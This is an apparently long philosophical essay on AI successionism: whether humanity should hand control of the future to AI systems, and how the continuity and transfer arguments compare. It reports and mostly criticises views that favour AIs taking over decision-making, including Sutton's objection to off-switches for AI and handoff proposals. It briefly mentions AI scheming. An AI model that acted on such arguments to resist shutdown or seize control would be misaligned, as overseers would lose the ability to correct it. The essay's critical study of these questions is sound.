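# Should Humanity Hand the Future to AI Successors Whose Values Are Not Inherited from Ours?

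## The question and the two arguments

An *AI successor* is an AI system, or a civilization of them, that takes over from humans the power to decide how the future goes. Some writers think this transfer of power would be good even if none of the successors' values came from ours, and a few think it would be good even if humans died out. Their view is called *successionism*. Opponents can reject it without claiming that human values are fine as they are. Many would accept very large changes in values, as long as the values change because those who hold them care and argue about them.

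A *valuer* is a being that cares about things and can judge them better or worse. People are valuers, and their values usually change as they argue, raise children, regret things and read books that trouble them. The *valuing process* is the continuing activity of caring, judging, arguing and learning through which valuers hold and revise their values. Much of the dispute is about whether a successor has to belong to that process, and what is lost if it doesn't.

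### Control and experience

AIs could succeed humans in two ways. In a *succession of control*, AIs instead of humans decide how the future goes, whether or not humans survive. In a *succession of experience*, AIs replace humans as the beings whose lives matter and can go well or badly.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to *reset* those goals. Most writing on succession of control instead treats the loss as a failure to restrain an AI. On the paper's definition, a population could receive everything it had ever asked for and still have lost control, because it could no longer ask for something else. The paper adds that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. A hospital that lets software choose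 the doses still decides whom it treats and why. So a *handoff*, which means giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems (many writers say "handover"), is a succession of control only if people can no longer take back the power to make those decisions.

Humans could give up control of the future and still live on in it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that some people in San Francisco want this, while a few welcome human extinction, provided something better follows. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, calls humanity a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the real software. A larger group wants humans to live on in comfort in a civilization that an AI directs. Teslo reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring a version of this, in which we build a godlike AI, satisfy ourselves that it is fully aligned, and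 then let it choose the direction for itself and for us. Elon Musk, quoted by Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, is less flattering about our position under superintelligence, saying we become "like pet Labradors". A Labrador's life can go very well, and it matters, but the dog does not make the household's decisions.

The opposite case is stranger but conceivable. A council of humans could govern trillions of conscious AIs, with hardly any other humans left. People would still make the decisions, but nearly everything good or bad would happen to AIs. In a third case, control passes to AIs that feel nothing, and humans then die out. AIs would run that world, but nothing in it would matter to anyone. Successionists who value consciousness would call this a failure, as would everyone else.

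### Who holds these views

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes a gathering of people who favour succession in its strong form. Samuel attended the invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants humanity to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so superior to us that we would want it to take our place. He asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as one torch that carries it, perhaps not the best one. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI.

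Attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the room that AI should stay a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, Samuel heard several incompatible hopes. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI direct both its own evolution and ours. A researcher from a major AI company could accept the end of humans, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human text.

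A different and much larger argument, about control alone, began in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October and published it, as a personal view, in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. Ball asks the reader to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to step back. If the same happens across the economy, competition pushes humans out of their leading place in commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. None of this requires anyone to decide that humans should yield. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the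 industry share a sense that the outcome is inevitable, not a belief that it is good.

Some people think a handoff would be good, at least in part. Mills reported in November that a number of Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had spoken publicly against the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Mills's report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Amodei distinguished machines that govern people from machines that do more of people's work. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds Amodei's denial hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's leaders have written, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI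 safety community supports a handoff. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks at the time, so the estimate deserves little weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says the only plan he knows of that avoids a handoff without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

Much of this is forecasting. Expecting humans to lose control is not in itself a reason to want it, and the two arguments below are about what we have reason to want.

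### Three kinds of successor

How strong either argument looks depends on where the successor got its values. Three cases need separate names.

A *copy* has human values as they stood at some moment and keeps them. For example, its builders might take the moral opinions of people in 2026 and make a system that acts on those opinions indefinitely.

An *heir* is an AI successor that began with human values and has since revised them. It might have started out caring about fairness roughly as we do, thought about it for a very long time, and reached a view that would startle us.

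An *outsider* is an AI whose values do not derive from ours in any way. They might have emerged from competition among machines, or from a training process that nobody designed to instill human values. The term describes only where the values came from, so an outsider could still agree with us on many points, by coincidence or because any intelligent being would come to agree on them.

Copies and heirs both have *inheritance of values*, meaning that they have their values because earlier valuers had theirs, through teaching, training or descent. The company researcher at Samuel's symposium was, in effect, claiming that today's AIs are on the way to being heirs. Mentioning the human text would be unnecessary if a successor's origins were irrelevant. The researcher was therefore conceding that inheritance matters, which makes the claim much more cautious than it sounded at the symposium.

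### The continuity argument

The *continuity argument* holds that changes of value must stay within the present valuing process. The reconstruction below combines points made by various critics of succession, none of whom puts the argument in quite this form.

1. Values change, and some of the changes are improvements.
2. A change improves our values only if it comes from the valuing of those who hold them.
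3. A successor with uninherited values stands outside that process.
4. So handing it the future replaces our values and does not improve them.

Premise 1 is an important concession. Many societies accepted slavery and later came to abhor it, and hardly anyone now regards that as just a change in fashion. By accepting the premise, defenders of the continuity argument give up the simpler position that the future should look like the present.

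The argument depends mostly on premise 2. On a mild reading, the premise says that when people reach a new view by their own reflection, that is fairly good evidence that the new view is better. But if some other test showed that an outsider's values were better, this reading would give no reason to prefer our own reflection. The argument therefore requires the stronger *constitutive claim* that coming from the valuers' own valuing is part of what *makes* a change an improvement of their values. As a rough comparison, an author may improve a novel by rewriting its last chapter, but a publisher who throws it away and prints a finer novel by somebody else has not improved the first book, even if readers are better off.

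Premise 3 is true of outsiders almost by definition, as long as they stay outside. But an outsider might persuade us, and then our values would have changed through our own valuing, with a stranger's help, as people have learned from strangers before. Ball seems to have something like this in mind. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, an account of his Harvard lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, AI systems may join the conversation by which people have built their civilization, but they must recognize it as a human conversation. The article criticizes Ball for resting this on history and saying too little about virtue or value. A defender of the constitutive claim might answer that the history is what makes the values ours. So the argument is aimed at an outsider that receives power without having persuaded anyone. Heirs are a harder case, because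 an heir may have revised its values entirely among machines, long after the last human took part in the discussion.

The conclusion also leaves open whether the outsider's values are worse than ours. The four lines alone do not imply that we should refuse to hand over the future, since a successionist could accept all four and be content to see our values replaced. The case for refusal needs the further premise that we have reason to want our values improved rather than replaced.

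A family example shows why the objection is not to change alone. A devout grandmother teaches her grandson to pray and to take the truth seriously. At nineteen, after years of arguing with her, he decides that the second lesson rules out the first, and he leaves her church. She may grieve, but she can follow how he got there, he judged her religion partly by standards she gave him, and she sometimes half concedes a point. Suppose instead that she has no grandson, and that after her death a stranger moves into her house who holds exactly the grandson's opinions and has never heard of hers. The stranger's beliefs are as far from her creed as the grandson's, so if something is missing in the stranger's case, it is the process by which her values led to his.

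Some of this case's appeal surely comes from family feeling, which proves nothing about values. The appeal weakens if we replace the grandson with an unrelated pupil, though I doubt many readers would find it gone.

His change also has to be a *legitimate value change*, meaning one that the valuer takes part in and directs. If somebody had drugged him into unbelief, the change would still have happened inside the family, but it would not have been legitimate.

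The same reasoning counts against *lock-in*, the fixing of one set of values so that later valuers cannot revise it. If the grandmother could bind all her descendants to her creed for good, her values would survive word for word, but nobody could ever improve them. A copy with enough power would do this to everyone. If the rulers of 1700 had owned such a machine, they might well have made slavery permanent. Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 and cares about improvement therefore has reason to resist both replacement, which discards our values, and lock-in, which keeps them but ends the activity of valuing. This rules out building a faithful copy and putting it in charge, which might seem the obvious alternative to handing power to an outsider.

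### The transfer argument

The case for handing over can also fit into four lines.

1. What matters is how much value the future holds.
2. AIs could realize or discover more of it than humans could.
3. Where values came from does not affect their worth.
4. So we should hand the future over to them.

The claim that AIs would realize more value differs from the claim that they would discover more. Realizing more value means producing more of what we already think good, such as long and happy lives. Minds that can run on many kinds of hardware and survive in places that would kill us could plausibly do that. Discovering more value means finding goods that we cannot now conceive of. In Faggella's account of the flame, AIs would do both. They would carry consciousness further than we can and have experiences we cannot imagine.

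Discovery is easiest to make sense of under *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values. If there are such truths, a better mind might find more of them. Without them, a successionist has to explain by whose standard the AI's new goods count as greater. Samuel presses this point in Vox, writing that value is always value *to someone* and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a fair challenge but not a decisive one, because things could be valuable to conscious AIs too. It does show that "more valuable" needs a judge, and that humans are the judges when the choice is made.

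Common sense supports premise 3. A proof is no less valid because a bad person found it, and people who reject a moral view only because of its origin are usually reasoning badly.

Premise 1 is a much stronger claim, because it implies that nothing matters except the amount of value, not even who decides. Amodei in effect rejects it in his reply to Mills, which thezvi reproduces in full. Advocates of autocracy have long said that it makes better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but holds that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI. Someone who agrees can accept that AIs would produce a better world by every other measure and still refuse to hand the future to them.

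The proponents Mills describes rely on the example of self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the software is safer, it makes sense for humans to drive much less. This small-scale version of the transfer argument works rather well because everyone agrees on what good driving is and the passenger still chooses the destination. Handing over the whole future is different because people disagree about what would count as success, and they would also give up the choice of which future to pursue.

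The argument also has a gap before its conclusion, because AIs that could realize more value might not do so. A successor with immense abilities might use them for something worthless by any standard, so the argument needs a further premise about what the successor would do. With that premise, the argument may lead further than its milder supporters intend. If the resources that support one human could support many AI lives of equal worth, a strict reading of premise 1 favours the AI lives. AIs would then replace humans as the ones who have experiences, as well as the ones in control.

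The two arguments do not quite contradict each other, because they address different questions. The transfer argument's third premise is that the worth of values does not depend on their origin. The constitutive claim is about whether a change counts as an improvement of our own values. A person can consistently believe that an outsider's values are as good as any and that adopting them wholesale would not improve ours. That person still has to decide whether to hand over the future. The decision depends on whether the amount of value in the future is all that matters, as the transfer argument's first premise holds, or whether it also matters that the future grows out of what present valuers care about.

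## The case for replacing humanity with better minds

Successionists usually start from something specific, such as how well artificial minds could live or the idea that those minds would be our children. Few argue from the quantity of value in the abstract. The different starting points lead to different conclusions, and some undercut each other.

### Better lives for the same resources

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can build creatures whose lives go much better than ours, we should let them have the planet. Shiller assumes we will be able to make minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, feel joy and write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice. Evolution favoured traits that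 helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we have no reason to think human lives are close to the best possible.

The moral part of the argument starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet if people in later centuries lost far more than we gained. But it is hard to say whom we would wrong. A policy that changes how everyone lives also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people will exist. Those who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one, and if their lives are still worth living, we have not made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. One response is that we still do wrong if we choose a world where people fare badly over one where different people would have fared well.

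Shiller points out that if this response gives us a reason not to choose the lower level of well-being, whoever would have it, it also gives us a reason to choose the higher one. Besides, nearly every large policy will do some harm in the far future, so people who counted only harms would have to oppose almost all of them. With these steps added, the argument runs as follows.

1. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
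2. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to ourselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
3. Humanity could give way to such beings at a comparatively low cost to itself.
4. So we should let them replace us.

Shiller's proposal involves no killing or coercion. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation, and would not bar anyone from having children. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should eliminate all animal life on Earth, because animals in the wild suffer so much. Some readers will take the footnote as a sign that one of his premises is wrong.

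He answers several objections. One is that imperfections give human lives their depth. He replies that designers could build in whichever imperfections are good for a life, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we already had the ideal amount. Another is that we could perfect ourselves instead. He replies that this would probably be harder than starting from scratch, and that perfected humans would still need farmland. He also offers to keep a token number of people in small communities for those who value humanity as part of the world's variety. That offer changes his conclusion to a claim about how to share out resources, because humanity would then not be extinct.

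Premise 2 owes some of its appeal to the words "future generations". In the climate case, everyone who might exist would be descended from people alive now, and many of us care about the climate for the sake of those descendants. In Shiller's case, the line of descent ends. He replies that it makes no moral difference whether our progeny are made of silicon or born from our bodies. He is right that the material makes no moral difference, but someone might also want later beings to carry on things that people now care about, and that wish doesn't depend on what the beings are made of.

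Premise 3 measures our loss mostly in comfort. Many people would mind very much if humanity ended, even painlessly and long after their own deaths. Shiller dismisses this concern as speciesism, a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. Premise 3 therefore depends on that charge, and anyone who rejects it can say that our loss would not be small.

The principle would also apply to our successors. If they learned to design minds that lived better still, they too should withdraw, and so on until no better lives were possible. Shiller could accept this. He allows that readers may take his paper as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. Those readers could deny that we can make artificial minds or ever know that we have made them, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe future generations much.

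The designers in Shiller's argument would make our successors wise, loyal, caring and good-humoured. These are human ideas of good character, so the successors would get their values from us. The argument therefore does not support handing the future to AIs whose values are not inherited from ours.

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher who edited an AI journal, reaches a similar conclusion from human wickedness in *After The Humans Are Gone*, a 2007 article in *Philosophy Now*. He compares humans to asteroids because we seem to have started a mass extinction. He traces the terrible ways we treat each other, including child abuse and rape, to dispositions that evolution built into us, and he doubts that education can remove them. So he proposes "Homo sapiens 2.0", a race of machines with only our good parts, including art and science, that would follow our best moral theories. He thinks we should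 leave once we have built it.

The evolutionary origin of human violence is weak evidence that it is incurable. An evolved disposition can still respond to law, upbringing and circumstances. Murder rates are many times higher in some countries than in others, though their people share the same evolutionary past, so something besides that past must explain much of the killing.

Dietrich considers an objection close to the continuity argument. Humans developed their scientific picture of the world slowly, after long ages of awe and mystery, whereas the machines would start with it. They would never have taken the sun for a god, so they might find nothing deep, and make no art and no profound science. He replies that philosophy would give them plenty to wonder at. They would not know why subjective points of view exist, or whether the morality of an act lies in its results or in the act itself,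 and they would count Aristotle and Kant as colleagues. If so, the successors he hopes for would be our heirs, continuing an argument that humans began, even though he looks forward to our extinction.

### Machines as our children

Other writers welcome succession because they see the machines as our descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, calls future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", and says this is why they alarm him less than they alarm others. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. On this view, a takeover by machines would be no more tragic than one generation replacing another.

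Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), compares AIs to children to argue against attempts to control them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of an essay in which Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. The essayist asked in return whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton began his answer by denying that human DNA is sacred. But people who object to being wiped out are not usually thinking of their DNA, and parents don't have to accept being killed by their children.

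The comparison with children has other problems. Children inherit because their parents grow old and die, but humanity as a whole is not dying of old age. As Kulveit notes, most people also want their own children to inherit the future, so successionism would mean disinheriting the human children they already have in favour of AIs.

Kinship also doesn't guarantee that a successor will be good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Sutton in an interview, observing that the Nazis were human and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Patel said that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but that they do try to give them decent values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on. Patel agreed, but thought we could still give children, or AIs, a good education.

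Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who should horrify us. He found it odd that this is a choice, since people feel so strongly about it. But if it is a choice, kinship cannot oblige us to let AIs replace us, because we could decline the kinship. The argument from kinship is stronger if kinship depends on facts, such as what the AIs have learned from us and whether they still care about any of it.

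John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses the idea more modestly. Part of his case is that our lives mean more if human-like lives continue after we die, which he calls a collective afterlife, and that artificial offspring could help to provide one. This is a reason to create them, but it doesn't require anyone to step aside, since human descendants can provide a collective afterlife too. And because his argument is about human-like lives, a civilization of outsiders would presumably add much less meaning to ours.

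Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October post in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader starts a computer's main software but passes on nothing of itself, so anyone who finds this image of humanity appealing has given up the claim that our successors would be our children.

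The children argument also attracts people who want to *become* the successors. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complains that the label "AI successionism" hides these people. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed humans, perhaps with their minds uploaded to computers. Moravec's phrase "ourselves in more potent form" could describe either merging with machines or dying out in their favour, though these are very different prospects.

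### From "will" to "should"

Sutton also argues that succession is coming whatever we want. He gave Patel the argument in four steps.

1. No government or organization dominates the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around inevitably gain resources and power.

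From these he concludes that succession will happen, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps, but two of them deserve more resistance than he gave them. The first, that nobody is in charge, is true, but it doesn't follow that nobody can stop succession. States have limited dangerous things without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though such agreements are hard to reach and easy to cheat on.

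The fourth step fits the relation between humans and chimpanzees better than relations among humans, where the cleverest people seldom rule. Power among humans depends a great deal on laws, armies and who owns what. A superintelligence might get around all of these, so the step could well be true, but it is a prediction about institutions as much as about minds. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat's report on a talk Sutton gave in Toronto in 2023, describes a similar doubt. The speakers agreed that progress can look inevitable, but that history contains unforeseen downturns, and culture and individual decisions can make a difference. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.

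Even if the four steps are sound, they do not show that succession would be good. An outcome can be inevitable without being good. Everyone now alive will die, and we spend a great deal of money on postponing it. Sutton seems aware of this, because he gave Patel separate reasons to "think positively". One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and AI is a success in that project. Another is that AI opens a new stage in the history of the universe. In his account, dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things that can design others. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, Sutton said, whereas designers can understand and change what they make.

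An event can be a turning point in cosmic history without being good. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs was a turning point in the history of life. Sutton's contrast between copying and design also fits present AI badly, because engineers design the training procedure but only partly understand the mind it produces. Patel raised a similar complaint, saying that power would pass very quickly to entities we don't fully understand.

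Sutton also argues that people should be open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel replied that someone in 1900s Russia who thought the tsar was ruining the country would have been right to want change, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks intended. Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly. Even if some succession is inevitable, people can still influence which kind they get, and most of the disagreement is about that.

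Sutton also doubts that humanity has much control to lose. He told Patel that most people have no say over nuclear weapons and that even citizens barely control their states. His conversation with Daniel Faggella, the organizer of the Worthy Successor symposium, is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. But a decision that most people cannot influence is still a human decision if a president or a general makes it. Others can argue with that person, vote them out or wait for a replacement, whereas no human would hold the office after a succession of control.

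Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", a condition that fits poorly with the rest of his argument. The fourth step of that argument is that the most intelligent beings will gain power whether or not anyone consents. If consent is required, then a succession that people oppose would be wrong even if they could not prevent it. In the Toronto talk, as Rifat reports it, Sutton compared some future AIs to citizens who live peacefully among people with other goals, and said that keeping such AIs as slaves would be unethical. But citizens share power with others, so the comparison supports giving AIs a place in society and does not support replacing everyone else in it.

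The inevitability argument is also hard to reconcile with Shiller's, in which the successors live wonderful lives because careful designers have chosen their traits. If Sutton is right that nobody is in charge, there may be no such designers, and the AIs that win the competition for resources may be nothing like the ones Shiller describes. Kulveit observes that successionists tend to defend the modest thesis that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good.

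Calling the outcome inevitable may also help bring it about. Teslo quotes someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and thinks rule by a hopefully benevolent AI is the only option left, since "we cannot stop at this point". Stopping would be easier if enough people in such jobs disagreed.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella's argument does not rely on inevitability, and he thinks AI should take over only if it is a worthy successor. The two main criteria are that it is conscious and that it can keep creating new powers for itself, a capacity he calls *autopoiesis* (self-making), a term from biology. The second criterion rests on *potentia*, a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza and uses to mean the whole range of powers by which living things persist, including shells, wings, language and reasoning. David Shapiro, a former believer in replacement, could describe *potentia*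 no more precisely than as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

Others who have discussed the idea with Faggella interpret it differently. The cosmologist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and something designed. His answer depends on whether the successors are conscious, a condition Faggella put in the title of their interview, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, describes the successor as a whole civilization rather than a single machine.

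Whether an AI is conscious and whether it can keep acquiring new powers are questions of fact that don't depend on human values, although nobody yet knows how to settle the first. The claim that these two properties make a being worthy of the future is a value judgement. Under Faggella's definition, we make that judgement, because the successor has to be one we would want to take our place. Unless moral realism is true, the successor is worthy only by human standards, including the standards of humans who care about consciousness and growth more than most people do.

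A critics' parable shows how such standards can go wrong. A walker in a forest meets a stranger who offers a much "forestier" one, with plastic plants and drones in place of birds. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell good, rustle in the wind and shelter insects. The stranger then offers plastic plants that do all of this even more, and calls any remaining reluctance backward. Most of us feel that the stranger has missed something, although it is hard to say what. If we cannot specify what is good about a forest, we should be careful about specifying what is good about love or happiness and then asking an AI to maximize it.

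The objection is easiest to check with quantities that have exact definitions. Some people in technology say that complexity is what matters. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. Random strings have the highest complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print them. Almost all strings are like this, since there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than itself. Maximizing complexity would therefore fill the universe with noise. Maximizing entropy would spread matter into a uniform gas, and maximizing negentropy, roughly the distance below peak entropy, would produce a motionless world at absolute zero.

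The objection applies, for example, to Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. He holds that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and in a text that Kulveit quotes, he asks his followers to help this process along. Verdon could reply that he cares about the living structures that capture the energy, not the gas. But then entropy is a by-product, and he still has to say what makes the structures good.

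This objection is weaker against Faggella, because he requires consciousness, which already excludes noise and gas. If *potentia* were his only criterion, it might favor indestructible self-copying probes that felt nothing, since they could be the beings best able to persist. Requiring consciousness excludes the probes, but Faggella then needs to say how much of one quality would make up for a loss of the other. *Potentia* is vague enough that it is hard to show that maximizing it leads to an absurd result, but that vagueness also makes it hard to use in choosing between two candidates.

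Defenders of succession have good replies to the parable. They say it is rigged, because a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and ask us to imagine a better one, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night and no mosquitoes. They add that the forests Americans now love are the result of violent change. Loggers have cut 96 percent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, less than 1 percent of the original forest survives in the East, and a fungus has nearly eliminated the American chestnut. A sudden change that brought back the great trees would be welcome.

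This reply refutes the views that we must keep things as they are and that improvement has to be gradual. But every feature of the better forest is there because people would enjoy or admire it. The reply shows that people can recognize an improvement on something they love, but succession would replace those people too.

In a related reply, defenders of replacement appeal to human judges. Someone might come to know an AI as a compassionate and poetic person and prefer it as a descendant to any child of their own, out of ordinary affection rather than by applying a formula. If we expect to feel this way in fifty years without having been tricked, the defenders ask, why not agree now? But the later opinion would be credible because it followed fifty years of acquaintance that could have gone badly, and people who adopt it now don't have that evidence.

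The other good reply is that Faggella is asking what kind of process should govern the future, including how democratic and decentralized it should be and how open it should stay to being wrong, rather than proposing to maximize a quantity. If so, the maximizing objection doesn't apply to him. Carlsmith's wiser civilization fits this reading easily. The talk of a flame that AIs could carry further than we can fits it less well, since "further" suggests a quantity. The reading also brings Faggella closer to his opponents, because the continuity argument is about a process too. They would still disagree about whether an outsider could be put in charge of that process without having taken part in it.

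A deeper difficulty concerns the word "better". *Why Should We Become Posthuman* (Vaccari, 2019) argues that calling posthumans better requires a standard of value that applies to both them and us, and that attempts to supply one fail. Vaccari concludes that the idea of posthumanity is unintelligible and has no moral force. That conclusion is too strong, because a child can reasonably believe that adults enjoy things children cannot yet understand, since adults were once children and can compare. John Stuart Mill used the same test for pleasures, trusting people who had experienced both kinds. A human who had slowly become something greater could perhaps make such a comparison, but an AI that had never been anything like a human could not, so Vaccari's objection is much more serious for such an AI than for transformed humans.

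### Why the idea spreads

If the arguments have so many gaps, something else must explain their growing popularity. Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, asks why it would spread whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the case that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will make human achievements obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned to equate technology with progress. The conflict between these thoughts is uncomfortable, and ideas that relieve the discomfort tend to catch on. Successionism relieves much of it by letting builders see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as a triumph.

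Kulveit argues that an ideology in favor of replacing humanity can arise without anyone designing it. People recombine ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for humanity, Moravec's view of AIs as our "mind children", the expanding circle of moral concern and the march of progress, and the most soothing combinations survive. AIs may now contribute, since some chatbot personas gain users' attention and protection by claiming to be conscious.

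Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes a different cause. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label, and people gain standing by building something disruptive and boasting that it will replace human labour. Both explanations could be partly right, but they imply different patterns of belief. If people become successionists to relieve anxiety, the belief should be most common among those who take the dangers of AI most seriously, whereas if they do it for status, it should be most common where others are watching and weaker in private.

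Neither account would show that successionism is false, because people often believe true things for bad reasons. A student may accept the theory of evolution only to annoy a strict parent, but that has no bearing on whether the theory is true. A causal explanation can still undermine a person's justification for a belief. If the discomfort would have led an engineer to the belief whether or not it was true, then the engineer's confidence is not evidence of its truth, and the engineer needs some other ground for holding it. A hundred colleagues under the same pressure did not reach their views independently, so the number of successionists at AI companies is poor evidence that they are right.

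The published arguments are less vulnerable, because anyone can check their premises without knowing why they were made. Minsky wrote in 1994, Dietrich in 2007 and Shiller in 2017, all before AI companies employed many people with this particular conflict to resolve. These dates are consistent with Kulveit's account, which explains why old ideas gain new supporters.

Kulveit's method also applies to his own side. A commenter under his essay objected that one could write a similar piece about the spread of AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of "doom" ideas and has made notes on them. Opponents of succession have a motive too, since nearly everyone would like to believe that their own kind is irreplaceable. Shiller makes this accusation when he asks readers to set aside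 their attachment to their own existence. If we discount the engineers' enthusiasm because it comforts them, we should discount some of our own revulsion for the same reason and assess the arguments by their premises.

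## The case for handing decisions to AIs that revise their values

Derek Shiller's artificial people would get their values from careful designers, and Richard Sutton's AIs would take over by being the most intelligent beings around. Neither writer says much in his argument about how the successors would go on thinking about right and wrong. That is the main concern of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), he argues that humans should let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided the AIs reflect carefully on ethics and change their values when they find good arguments for doing so. He wrote the essay as a personal guest post for the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate very fast AI progress.

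He doesn't want humans to die out. The handoff he hopes for might happen gradually, as societies give political rights to *digital minds* (conscious beings that run on computers) and these minds come to outnumber human voters. It would be a succession of control if humans could not reverse it. The AIs would probably start out as heirs, since they would learn many of their moral intuitions from human writing. But he would let them adopt any values they reached through argument, including values that no human has ever held.

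### Virtue, competence and speed

People evolved to leave descendants, and became only as kind as that required. Companies build AIs with moral aims in mind, so Bentham's Bulldog sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or honourable an AI could be. He thinks current AIs are already friendlier and more reflective than people. He suspects that if Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He accepts that politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how an AI would use a president's powers, because a scheming AI would be polite too. He therefore wants strong evidence against scheming before any handoff.

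His other two reasons are competence and speed. A world with superintelligence would face very hard problems, such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them in competition, or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilizations. AIs would be better at solving these than humans, and some threats might need a faster response than any human could give.

Competence and speed are good reasons to let AIs carry out a policy, but people could still choose its aims, as the hospital does when it lets software set the doses. To show that AIs should also choose the aims, he needs the claim about virtue and a further argument about moral error.

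### Why the AIs should change their minds

Nearly every past society did things that we now find appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get morality right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that our neglect of wild animals is probably one of our own errors. They make up almost all the conscious beings alive, and many of them suffer, but most people have never thought about whether this matters. Our treatment of digital minds could become a worse error. If such minds are possible, there could be so many of them that they would experience nearly all future joy and suffering, and humans might neglect them as they have neglected others unlike themselves.

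For this reason he rejects lock-in as firmly as any defender of the continuity argument. He also doubts that humans with wise AI advisers would do much better. Most people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. People also make the moral changes they mind least, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones they are most reluctant to correct, and advice would not get them to do it.

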